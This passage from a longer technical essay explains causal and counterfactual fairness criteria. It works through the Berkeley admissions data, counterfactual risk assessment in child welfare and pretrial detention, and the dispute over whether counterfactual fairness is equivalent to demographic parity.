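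- Dividing the total effect into direct and indirect parts also requires that no unrecorded common cause link the mediators to the decision or to A. An applicant's experience, for example, might affect both the role they choose and their chance of getting it.
- Every comparison needs people from both groups. If nobody in group 1 had applied for role Y, the data couldn't show how the employer would treat them there.

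A further, technical condition connects a person's role choice in one group with their selection in the other. Even a randomised experiment couldn't check it, because nobody is in both groups at once.

These assumptions are strong, but weaker than the full structural equations that counterfactual fairness generally needs. Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model* only requires the analyst to sort the variables into four sets: the attribute, the common causes, the mediators and the outcome. They proved that the arrows within each set don't affect how the gap is split.

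The word "direct" can mislead, because any effect that passes through a mediator the analyst leaves out is counted as direct. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, stress that the choice of recorded variables determines how much bias there is to remove. Without a column for role, all of the employer's 0.2 would look direct.

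*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examines the 19-percentage-point gap between women's and men's chances of a low income in the Adult census data, and finds that about 16 points are direct. But a census form can't record everything through which sex affects income, so much of the 16 may have come through unrecorded mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim studied US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated the direct part at $9,980, give or take about $1,000, and the part that ran through family status, education and type of work at $5,126. (Together with the spurious part, the published estimates don't add up exactly to $14,000.) They read the direct part as evidence of unequal treatment, which holds only if the data include every important mediator.

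### Parts that cancel out

A gap can be zero even when its parts are large, because the parts can cancel out. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap (RD) was below 0.01, while the direct and indirect parts were each about 0.8 in size, with opposite signs.

Counterfactual fairness can also miss discrimination when two effects cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where sex affects performance, so that women perform one unit better than men on average, but the company pays men one unit more than women for the same performance. Any given woman would earn the same if she were a man, because her performance would fall by one unit and the company would pay her one unit more for it. Her pay is therefore counterfactually fair, even though the company underpays her for her work. The total effect of sex on her pay is zero, so the underpayment shows up only when the direct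 effect is measured separately.

The direct effect is an average, so it can hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. In another of their examples, a company is 20 points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. The direct effect is 20 points within each age group, but it averages zero over all applicants and between 3 and 4 points over women, who tend to be younger in this example. So a nonzero direct effect is evidence of direct discrimination, if the assumptions hold, but a direct effect of zero isn't evidence that there is none.

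### Which routes are fair?

Counterfactual fairness allows no effect of A, while *path-specific fairness* allows any effect except those along causal paths that someone has judged unfair. To check path-specific fairness, the analyst gives A its counterfactual value along the unfair paths and keeps its actual value along the others.

To test counterfactual fairness for the 800 members of group 1 who applied for role X, the analyst changes their group and lets their choice of role change as a result. If 400 of them would have chosen role Y as members of group 2, and no role Y applicants in group 1 would have switched to role X, the 800 applicants' average chance of selection rises from 20% to 45%. To test a path-specific criterion that permits effects through role choice, the analyst keeps them in role X, and their chance is 20% in either group.

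| Criterion | Employer's result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Fails | Rates are 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails if A affects role choice | More of group 1 would have applied for role Y |
| Path-specific fairness, role choice permitted | Passes | A has no other route to the decision |
| Conditional parity within roles | Passes | Both groups get 20% and 70% |

Several researchers proposed versions of this idea at about the same time. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst name *resolving variables*, which A may influence in ways that people accept as non-discriminatory, and look for routes from A to the decision that avoid them. Kusner and colleagues give a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness in an appendix to their paper. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and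 Chiappa (2019) based their criteria on effects along particular paths, and in the admissions case the direct path is the unfair one. Such an effect may be an average over a population or a comparison for one individual. The average can miss discrimination that individual comparisons would catch, as the hiring example with young and older applicants showed.

None of these methods can determine which routes are fair, so the analyst has to judge, and the verdict on the employer depends on that judgement. If members of group 1 prefer role X, many people would consider the route fair. Far fewer would if recruiters had steered them towards it, or had advertised role Y where they were unlikely to see it. Both explanations are consistent with the same graph, A → role → Ŷ, and the same numbers.

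Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure takes the permitted variables as an input, and they leave the choice of those variables to law and social norms, which they call "business necessity". In the census example, the analyst decides that pay differences due to age, race and nationality are acceptable and those due to education and work are not. An analyst who accepted differences due to education would reach a different conclusion from the same data.

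Di Stefano and colleagues offer three conditions for a variable that a fair model may use: it wasn't measured before A, it doesn't directly measure a discriminatory attribute, and it is relevant to the task. Their example is income in lending, when the protected attribute is race. This is a good rule for excluding variables like blood pressure, but it is too simple for income, which is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan but may also be low because employers discriminated.

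Treating all common causes or all mediators as one category may also be too coarse. For instance, a lender might be able to justify using age but not neighbourhood. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) extends the split to the spurious part of the gap and gives conditions under which data are sufficient to do this.

The split helps in choosing a remedy, whichever causal routes one considers acceptable. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a decision rule with a gap of 0.35, of which about 0.23 was spurious, 0.07 direct and 0.05 indirect. Banning direct discrimination would have left a gap of 0.28, while removing the influence of the common cause would have left 0.12. For the employer with two roles, a ban on direct discrimination would leave the gap unchanged, but opening more places in role X or encouraging group 1 to apply for role Y might narrow it.

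### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known real case resembles the employer's. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to 101 graduate departments. It admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 men and 34.6% of 4,321 women, a gap of 9.6 points. Peter Bickel and two colleagues found that admission rates within departments generally did not differ significantly between the sexes. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. In 1975, they concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination and attributed the gap to earlier social pressures.

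Most later papers use a smaller version of the data, which comes with the statistics software R and covers only the six largest departments:

| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
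| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30.4% | 44.5% |

The gap here is 14 percentage points, the figure Plečko and Bareinboim use. About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did.

The split from earlier in this section can be applied to these numbers if one assumes there are no common causes. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, with the women's applications unchanged, 30.2% of the women would have got in. The actual figure was 30.4%, so the direct part is about −0.1 points and department choice accounts for the entire gap.

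The other order gives a different result. If women had applied where the men did and kept their own admission rates, 51.6% would have been admitted, 7 points more than the men. The direct part is about −7 points, in women's favour, and the indirect part is about 21. About 5 of the 7 points of difference between the two orders come from department A, which admitted 82% of the women who applied. Only 108 women applied there, so the first order gives the department little weight, while the second gives it a lot. Neither order shows a sign of direct discrimination against women overall, but it isn't quite right to say that the departments treated both sexes the same.

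### When conditioning hides discrimination

Comparing people within departments or roles leaves out everything that happened before they applied. If recruiters had steered group 1 into role X, conditional parity would still hold. An employer could also create the categories itself by sending group 1 to badly paid jobs and then comparing pay only within each job.

Conditioning can also hide discrimination in the decision itself. Suppose half of group 2's applicants for role Y are experienced. The employer selects 90% of those and 50% of the others, or 70% overall. Members of group 1 have heard that role Y isn't for people like them, so only the experienced ones apply, and the employer selects 140 of these 200 applicants, which is also 70%. Conditional parity holds because the two groups have the same selection rate within the role. But an experienced applicant from group 1 is 20 percentage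 points less likely to be selected than an equally experienced applicant from group 2. With equal treatment, the employer would have selected 180 of the 200.

A gap in selection rates can also suggest bias where there is none. An employer who treated everyone equally would select 90% of group 1's applicants for role Y and 70% of group 2's, and would seem biased against group 2.

The problem in both cases is that unrecorded experience affects both the choice of role and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel in the 1970s. His example of a hidden factor was the applicant's state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues add department-specific technical skills. They note that most later fairness papers use the Berkeley case without addressing the objection, and they set out to test for discrimination while allowing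 for such a factor.

If there are no hidden common causes, several definitions of "no direct effect of sex" lead to the same test, conditional parity within departments. Failing the test means there is discrimination, but passing it doesn't rule discrimination out, because opposite effects might cancel.

With a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, conditional parity is no longer a valid test. Bhadane and colleagues replace it with an inequality that Pearl derived for a different purpose. The reasoning is as follows:

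1. Suppose sex affects admission only through the choice of department. Then department C, for example, would either admit or reject a given person, whatever their sex.
2. The share of people whom C would admit must be at least as large as the share of all men who applied there and got in. It must also be at least as large as the same share for women.
3. The same is true of the people whom C would reject.
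4. Everyone belongs to one of these two kinds, so their shares add up to 1. The larger of the two "applied and got in" shares plus the larger of the two "applied and was rejected" shares therefore can't exceed 1.

If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, sex must have had a direct effect, provided that no hidden factor is linked to sex itself. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that if the sum is at most 1 for every department, some model without a direct effect fits the data perfectly, so no other test of such data could prove a direct effect.

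They applied the test to the six departments, drawing a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data. None violated the inequality. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data, in contrast to Bickel's finding of no discrimination.

That conclusion is right, but the test could not have come out differently. The sum for department C is the largest of the six, and it is only 0.32, because 11% of all women applied there and were admitted and 21% applied and were rejected. Even if department C had admitted every man and no women, the sum would have been 0.44, because only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there. The same is true of the other five departments. The test could have detected discrimination only if large shares of both men and women had applied to the same department.

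The corresponding limits on the size of the direct effect are just as wide. If everyone had applied to department C, the effect of being a woman on the chance of admission could be anything from −81 to +74 percentage points. Data on more applicants with the same pattern of choices wouldn't narrow this range, since it isn't due to sampling error. Records of the applicants' qualifications might narrow it, if those qualifications are what affected both where people applied and who got in.

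## What if the counterfactual is about the decision and not the person?

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in another group. Other counterfactuals in fairness research keep the person's group the same and change the institution's decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal criteria into two families, those that alter the protected attribute and those that alter the decision.

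Criteria that alter the decision suit risk assessment, where a tool predicts harm so that someone can prevent it. A school might predict which students will fail an exam and give them tutors. But its records come from years in which some students already had tutors. A student who would have failed without a tutor but passed with one appears in the records as a pass, so a tool trained on those records classes such students as not needing help.

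### Risk without help

Let D = 1 if the institution intervenes and D = 0 if it doesn't. Y⁰ is the outcome a person would have without the intervention, and Y¹ is the outcome with it. The recorded outcome Y equals Y¹ for people who received the intervention and Y⁰ for everyone else. In this literature, Y = 1 usually stands for the harm and Ŷ = 1 for a high-risk label, so 1 no longer means the favourable result.

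Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 40% of each group would come to harm without help. An institution helps everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, and its help prevents half the harm. The records show harm to 400 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2. Group 1 looks twice as risky, although both groups have the same rate of harm without help (Y⁰). If the institution relied on the records and moved its help to group 1, the number of people harmed in group 2 would rise from 200 to 400.

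Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, therefore replace Y with Y⁰ in three common criteria:

- *Counterfactual base-rate parity:* P(Y⁰ = 1 | A) is the same in every group, so the groups would suffer harm at equal rates without help.
- *Counterfactual predictive parity:* P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ, A) is the same in every group, so a high-risk label means the same risk whoever gets it, and so does a low-risk label.
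- *Counterfactual equalised odds:* P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰, A) is the same in every group. Among people who would come to harm without help, the tool labels equal shares of each group high-risk, and likewise among people who wouldn't.

Statistical parity has no such version, because it concerns only the labels and not what happens to people afterwards.

The choice between Y and Y⁰ can reverse the verdict on a tool. Imagine one that labels exactly the 400 people in each group who would come to harm without help:

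| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, recorded outcomes | 0/600 = 0% | 200/800 = 25% |
| Precision, recorded outcomes | 400/400 = 100% | 200/400 = 50% |
| False positive rate, outcomes without help | 0/600 = 0% | 0/600 = 0% |
| Precision, outcomes without help | 400/400 = 100% | 400/400 = 100% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of unharmed people whom the tool labels high-risk, and *precision* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. This perfect tool seems, from the records, to raise false alarms about the 200 people in group 2 whom the help saved from harm.

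### When do the two versions agree?

As shares of a group,

recorded harm = harm without help − harm that help prevented.

For group 2 this is 40% − 20% = 20%. So two groups with equal rates of recorded harm would have had equal rates without help only if help prevented harm for the same share of each group. (Any harm the help caused counts as negative prevention.) Coston and colleagues proved an equivalent condition for base rates, and longer ones for predictive parity and equalised odds. They think these conditions will rarely hold. In child welfare and criminal justice, research suggests that institutions intervene more often against some racial groups even at the same level of risk, and an intervention may also work better for one group than for another. The prevented shares could still match by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect them to.

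Correcting a tool with recorded outcomes can therefore create the disparity it is meant to remove. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk without treatment. Treatment cut the risk by 90% and reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. They applied a standard correction for equalised odds, based on recorded outcomes. Before the correction, people who would have come to harm without treatment had an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. Afterwards, their average was 0.42 in the group with more treatment and 0.36 in the group with less, so the correction understated need more in the group that already got less help. *Reweighing*, which gives training cases different weights to even out the groups' recorded base rates and so encourage statistical parity, had a similar effect, because it made the counterfactual base rates unequal.

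### The child-welfare hotline

Coston and colleagues also used real data on over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate a family. The outcome was whether someone called about the family again within six months. The researchers trained a standard model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on only the calls that led to no investigation.

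To evaluate both models, they needed Y⁰ for the investigated families too. They estimated it with a *doubly robust* method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets investigated and works if either model is right. It starts from each call's predicted risk. For calls without an investigation, it adds the prediction error divided by the probability of no investigation, so that each also represents similar calls that workers did investigate. By this estimate, the counterfactual model ranked calls by risk better than the standard model, and its predicted risks were close to the actual rates for both black and white families. The standard model underestimated the risk for both groups. Recorded outcomes gave the opposite impression and made the counterfactual model look unfair by race, because investigations were more common in black families' cases and reduced later calls.

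Nobody knows the true Y⁰ of the investigated families, so the researchers also compared the scores with what social workers later decided:

| | Standard model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for placing the child outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AUC for offering the family services | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Placement cases caught if workers investigate half of all calls | about 50% | 73% |

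Random scores would get an AUC of 0.5, so the standard model did slightly worse than chance on both decisions. This comparison assumes that social workers judge risk well. The choice of outcome may also explain part of the standard model's failure, since a child who no longer lives at home is probably less likely to be the subject of another call. The model would then learn to rate the most serious cases as low risk, which is the kind of error the counterfactual model is supposed to avoid.

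The experiment supports training on Y⁰, but it provides little evidence about correcting unfairness. The recorded base rates and error rates hardly differed by race in these data, so Coston and colleagues tested the corrections only on simulated people.

### Correcting an existing tool

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, developed a way to meet counterfactual equalised odds, and used a simulated school district to show why the recorded version isn't enough. Of the students who would fail without a tutor, 60% in the minority group already have one, against 40% in the majority. A new tool labels 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes high-risk in both groups, so it meets equalised odds on the records. If tutoring always works, every tutored student is a recorded pass, and the tool finds this share of the students who need a tutor:

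- minority: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%
- majority: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%

If the district gave tutors only to the students the tool labelled, the share of needy minority students with a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

Their method takes the high-risk and low-risk labels from an existing tool and flips some of them at random. The chance of a flip depends only on the person's group and original label, so with two groups there are four probabilities. The method chooses the probabilities that minimise errors in predicting Y⁰ while keeping the gaps in counterfactual false positive and false negative rates within a chosen limit. The errors and gaps are weighted sums of the four probabilities, so this is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that standard software solves easily. The developer doesn't need to know how the tool works internally, which matters because many such tools are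 commercial secrets.

Mishler and colleagues tried this on 5,278 defendants in Florida with scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the reoffending data. They counted anyone who left jail within three days as released, and set a limit of 5 percentage points on each gap:

| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
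| Counterfactual false negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

Here a false positive is a high-risk label for someone who wouldn't reoffend if released. The method changed 9% of all labels, and the overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. Most of the changes affected white defendants, who had 23% of their low-risk labels switched to high-risk at random. Mishler and colleagues present the results as an illustration, because they only had data on sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge, and a judge deciding on release knows much more.

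### Overlapping and small groups

In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) extend these error rates to groups that combine several attributes, such as older black patients. They compare every pair of groups and report the average gap, the largest gap and the variance of the gaps. They also propose a *u-value*, which an auditor calculates by shuffling the group labels many times to see what gaps would arise by chance. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than an accepted limit. A low u-value is evidence that the model stays within the limit. The test assumes by default that the model is unfair, so an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass.

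They applied this to a COVID-19 model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to decide which patients to transfer to special hospitals. The data covered 3,519 patients in six groups by age and race. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the average gap and the largest gap both indicated unfairness, mostly between older and younger patients. But the groups had to include a mixed category of "other" races, which made up 7% of patients, and the estimates for some groups were very uncertain.

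*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) follows up on the same problem by calculating a small group's error rate from the overall rate. If a group makes up 10% of the people who would be fine without treatment, but 20% of the false positives among them, its false positive rate is twice the overall rate. The method can also use data on patients who never got a risk score, since their records still show how group membership relates to age, illness and so on. In simulations, it gave estimates for every group even in samples of 100 people, where the earlier method often gave none. It requires an extra assumption, that group membership doesn't help predict Y⁰ once the other recorded facts are known. Discrimination that affects health in unrecorded ways would violate this assumption, though simulations suggested that the method tolerates some violation.

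### Principal fairness

Y⁰ describes how much risk a person faces, but not whether the intervention would help. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use both Y⁰ and Y¹. For a judge who can detain or release a defendant, the two outcomes give four types of people. *Principal fairness* requires the judge to detain equal shares of each group within every type, as in their invented example:

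| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Detained, group 1 | Detained, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | | | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

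The judge meets principal fairness but not statistical parity, because the types aren't equally common in both groups. Imai and Jiang proved that principal fairness would imply statistical parity if they were. The judge also fails counterfactual equalised odds. The judge detains 190 of the 290 defendants in group 1 who would commit a crime if released (66%) and 160 of the 260 in group 2 (62%), because a larger share of those in group 1 are of the dangerous type.

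The criterion doesn't determine which types a judge should detain. A judge who detained 80% of safe defendants and 20% of preventable ones would pass, as long as the shares were the same in both groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses the criterion to compare the same judges' decisions with and without a pretrial risk score, measuring whether the largest gap between groups within a type is smaller when the judges see the score.

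### What the analyst has to assume

Estimating Y⁰ for people who got help takes two main assumptions. (A third is that helping one person doesn't affect another's outcome.)

- *No unmeasured confounding of the decision:* the records include everything that influenced both the decision and Y⁰. People without help then show what would have happened to people with the same record who got it.
- *Overlap:* people with every kind of record have some chance of getting no help.

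The example of the two groups fails the overlap condition because everyone in group 2 got help, so the records alone can't show that 40% of them would have come to harm without it. If a random half of group 2 had got help, 200 of the 500 people without it would have come to harm, and the records would show the 40% rate. In the Allegheny data, about a fifth of calls had an estimated chance of investigation above 99%. Mishler and colleagues left those calls out, arguing that nobody needs a risk score when the decision is already certain.

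The confounding assumption cannot be tested with the records, but it concerns a single decision at a known time, and the hotline's files hold most of what the call workers saw. Coston and colleagues note that counterfactual fairness, by contrast, requires an analyst either to give up important predictors, such as a person's history, or to write down a full causal model.

Experiments could also settle more when the counterfactual is about the decision. Despite their name, the counterfactual versions of predictive parity and equalised odds need only the second of Pearl's levels, intervention. The group and the label are both fixed before the decision, so a trial that withheld help at random would measure everything required, although it would often be unethical. No trial could show what each applicant's life would have been like with a different race. Principal fairness falls between these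 cases because it concerns the decision but needs both outcomes for the same person, which no trial can show. Imai and Jiang therefore assume that detention never causes a crime, which rules out the backlash type in their own example.

Coston and colleagues give another reason not to vary the protected attribute. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A tool that scored her as if she had always been male might deny her the tutor she needs. This argument is strong when a high score leads to help, but weaker when it leads to detention, because a defendant would be locked up for a risk that past discrimination created.

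When the confounding assumption is doubtful, an analyst can report a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how far the unseen outcomes may differ from those of similar people whose outcomes are known. Suppose 80% of a group got no help and 30% of those people came to harm. If the other 20% would, without help, have had a rate within 10 points of that, the whole group's rate without help lies between 28% and 32%.

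The same calculation gives a *breakdown* level, the amount of confounding at which a disparity could disappear. If a second group had a rate of 33% among the 80% without help, a difference of 7.5 points in opposite directions in the two groups would put both at 31.5%. Rambachan and colleagues applied the approach to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which sees defaults only among applicants who took out a loan. In an analysis that ignored confounding, a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how much confounding would remove that difference, so that people who know the bank's lending can judge whether that much is plausible.

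## Is counterfactual fairness equivalent to statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity are equivalent. If they are right, an auditor could check either one by counting, without a causal model. Some later work treats the equivalence as settled. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites it to conclude that counterfactual fairness has the same trouble with proxies as parity does.

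Counterfactual fairness and statistical parity are not equivalent in general. Counterfactual fairness implies parity under an assumption that is built into most published causal models but often fails in real data. Parity implies counterfactual fairness only under much stronger assumptions.

### The two theorems

One of Rosenblatt and Witter's theorems states that every counterfactually fair predictor meets parity. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the proof goes like this:

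1. Take a member of group 1. Counterfactual fairness means that their chance of selection is the same as it would be if they belonged to group 2.
2. Average over everyone in group 1. Their actual selection rate, s₁, must equal the rate they would have had as members of group 2.
3. In group 2, a person's result depends only on their background variables, U. If U has the same distribution in both groups, the members of group 1 would have had the same selection rate there as the actual members, s₂.
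4. Therefore s₁ = s₂.

Step 3 requires U to be independent of A, the protected attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter treat this independence as part of the definition, because Kusner and colleagues define background variables as factors that no recorded variable causes. But A and U can be associated without A causing U, for example if they share a cause.

Where the assumption holds, the theorem implies that a gap in selection rates is enough to show that a predictor isn't counterfactually fair, whatever the structural equations are. Bhadane and colleagues proved the same result for unconfounded models of the Berkeley admissions. However, a predictor with no gap may still be counterfactually unfair.

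Kusner and colleagues had already pointed out the link in an appendix, with the further condition that the record determines every background variable the predictor uses. That condition matters because software often has to work with estimates of such variables. Suppose knowledge follows the same standard normal distribution in both groups. A test measures it exactly in group 2, but in group 1 the score also includes random noise with the same variance as knowledge. The best estimate for a member of group 1 is then half their score, which pulls the estimates towards the average. A college that admits everyone with an estimate above 1 admits 16% of group 2 but only 8% of group 1, which violates statistical parity. It also violates counterfactual fairness, because a change of group would change how well the test measures a person. The college would meet both criteria if it used true knowledge.

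Rosenblatt and Witter's other theorem goes from parity to counterfactual fairness. It states that a trivial modification makes any predictor that meets parity counterfactually fair:

1. Take a predictor that meets parity and call its output u.
2. Because of parity, u is independent of A, as a background variable should be.
3. Declare u to be the background variable, and let the new predictor simply output u.
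4. Changing A doesn't change a background variable, so the prediction stays the same.

The new predictor gives each person the same result as the old one. If the theorem were right, every predictor that satisfies statistical parity would already be counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness is not equivalent to statistical parity, because a selection rule can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. In the first employer's causal model, U runs evenly from 0 to 100 and members of group 2 get 20 extra points. Suppose the employer selects the 40% with the lowest scores in group 1 and the 40% with the highest scores in group 2. Parity holds, but people with a U below 40 would be selected only if they were in group 1, and people with a U above 60 only if they were in group 2. A change of group would therefore reverse the decision for 80% of people.

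In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, explains the mistake. Step 3 treats a number the analyst made up as if it were a real cause of people's results, an error he calls *reification*. The employer's decision can still change when a person's group changes, even if the analyst calls it a background variable.

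Rosenblatt and Witter are slightly more careful in their conclusion, where they call the definitions "basically equivalent when considered across an entire population". But counterfactual fairness was meant to protect individuals.

### The correlation that no data reveal

Silva also gives a counterexample with a less strange hiring rule. Each person has two *potential scores*, the one they would get as a member of group 1 and the one they would get as a member of group 2. Suppose both follow normal distributions, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them. The employer selects everyone who scores above their own group's average. That is half of each group, so parity holds whatever ρ is.

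Counterfactual fairness depends on ρ. If ρ = 1, someone who is one standard deviation above average in one group would also be one standard deviation above average in the other, so changing their group would not change any decision. If ρ = 0, a person's score in one group carries no information about their score in the other, and changing their group would reverse the decision for half of all people.

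In general, the share of people whose decision would change is arccos(ρ)/π. We can show this by measuring both potential scores in standard deviations from their averages and picturing each person as an arrow pointing in a random direction from a centre. The two scores are how far the arrow reaches along two lines through the centre, which are separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The decision changes if one score is positive and the other is negative. The arrows for which this happens fill two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ), so their share of the full circle is 2 arccos(ρ)/(2π), or arccos(ρ)/π.

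| ρ | Share whose decision would change | Chance of selection in the other group for someone one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 0% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from data, even from a randomised experiment, because nobody ever has both scores. A critic of the employer can therefore always choose a value of ρ that is consistent with the records and makes the decisions unfair. An analyst who assumes that ρ is at least 0.5 can still conclude that at most a third of decisions would change. Silva would like more work on such ranges.

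With enough causal assumptions, parity implies counterfactual fairness. In the earlier equation, score = 60 + 10A + U, A is 0 or 1 and U is independent of A. If a developer considers only predictors of the form b × score + c × A, the average prediction is 10b + c higher in the group with A = 1, so parity requires c = −10b. The predictor is then b × (60 + U), which is counterfactually fair because it depends only on U.

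Parity is enough here only because we assumed that everyone gains exactly 10 points from being in the other group. If some people gained 20 and others nothing, the two groups' scores could look exactly as they do here, but the predictor would be unfair. More generally, parity guarantees counterfactual fairness if everyone would keep their rank after a change of group and the predictor rises with the score in both groups, because the same rank then gets the same prediction in either group.

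### Six algorithms on the law-school data

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year grades from the law-school survey. One is an ordinary model, and three are based on Kusner and colleagues' levels of assumption. The other two adjust the ordinary model's predictions to enforce parity directly. *Standardising* turns a prediction that is one standard deviation above the group's average into one that is one standard deviation above the overall average. *Percentile matching* replaces each prediction with the one at the same percentile overall, so the top 10% of each group get the predictions of the top 10% overall.

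To test for parity, they split students into four groups by race and sex, ranked all the predictions and compared the groups' average ranks. The H statistic is large when these averages are far apart. The p-value is the chance of getting an H at least as large as the one observed if the predictions had the same distribution in every group.

| Method | What it uses | H | p-value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
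| "Level 1" | Everything except race and sex | 221 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Standardising | Corrected predictions | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| Percentile matching | Corrected predictions | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Full | Everything | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |

Level 2 showed no sign of a gap, as the theorem predicts. The two parity methods also showed no sign of one, and they had less error and needed much less computation. Rosenblatt and Witter state that these simple methods beat all three existing ones in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. But on these data, Level 3 was more accurate than either parity method, although it failed the parity test.

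Level 3 fails even though it uses only residuals, which should be independent of race and sex. The LSAT residuals clearly differed between the groups (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). Subtracting a predicted score makes the groups' averages roughly equal, but not the spread or shape of their scores. Rosenblatt and Witter say Level 3 "ostensibly" satisfies counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that this label means nothing if the causal model is wrong. He seems to be right, and by Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem, the failed test is evidence that the model is wrong.

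He also objects to their version of Level 1, which used everything except race and sex. This is fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues rejected in the red-car example.

The experiment doesn't show whether the criteria are equivalent, because it mainly measured parity. Levels 2 and 3 counted as perfectly counterfactually fair by construction because they use only hidden variables, regardless of whether those variables are the right ones. There was no real causal model for judging the counterfactual fairness of the parity methods. Rosenblatt and Witter report that their findings also held on loan data from Home Credit and on artificial health-care data that they generated from a causal model.

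### Keeping people in order

Standardising and percentile matching don't change the order of people within a group. If the ordinary model predicts a higher grade for one black man than for another, so does the corrected version. Rosenblatt and Witter propose *preserving group ordering* as a separate goal. In their plot of predictions for 40 randomly chosen black men, the order was the same under the ordinary model and both parity methods, but changed drastically from one of the three levels to the next. They think a stable order would make fair algorithms easier to trust. In their view, someone who does better than another person under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone.

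The problem with this argument is that members of a group don't all face the same conditions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets parity by admitting only women who faced fewer barriers. Suppose one woman scored 75 after losing 5 points to such barriers, and another scored 70 after losing 20. Without the barriers they would have scored 80 and 90, so a fair predictor would have to rank the second woman higher.

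Silva thinks changes in order should be expected when methods use different information to predict a noisy outcome. He compared the ordinary model's ranking of 40 black students with the ranking by their actual grades, and the two matched poorly. So there seems to be little reason to require a fair predictor to keep the same order as the ordinary model.

Rosenblatt and Witter also proved that counterfactual fairness can conflict with preserving people's order. In their example, a coin toss makes exactly one of two people charming. The predictor favours the charming person if both are short and the other person if both are tall. Each person has a 50% chance of success at either height, so the predictor is counterfactually fair, but changing both people's height always reverses their order. Silva objects that the example makes one person's charm depend on the other's, and counterfactual fairness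 doesn't cover such links between people. The example also relies on the looser wording of the definition, which compares only probabilities.

### Counterfactual fairness without parity

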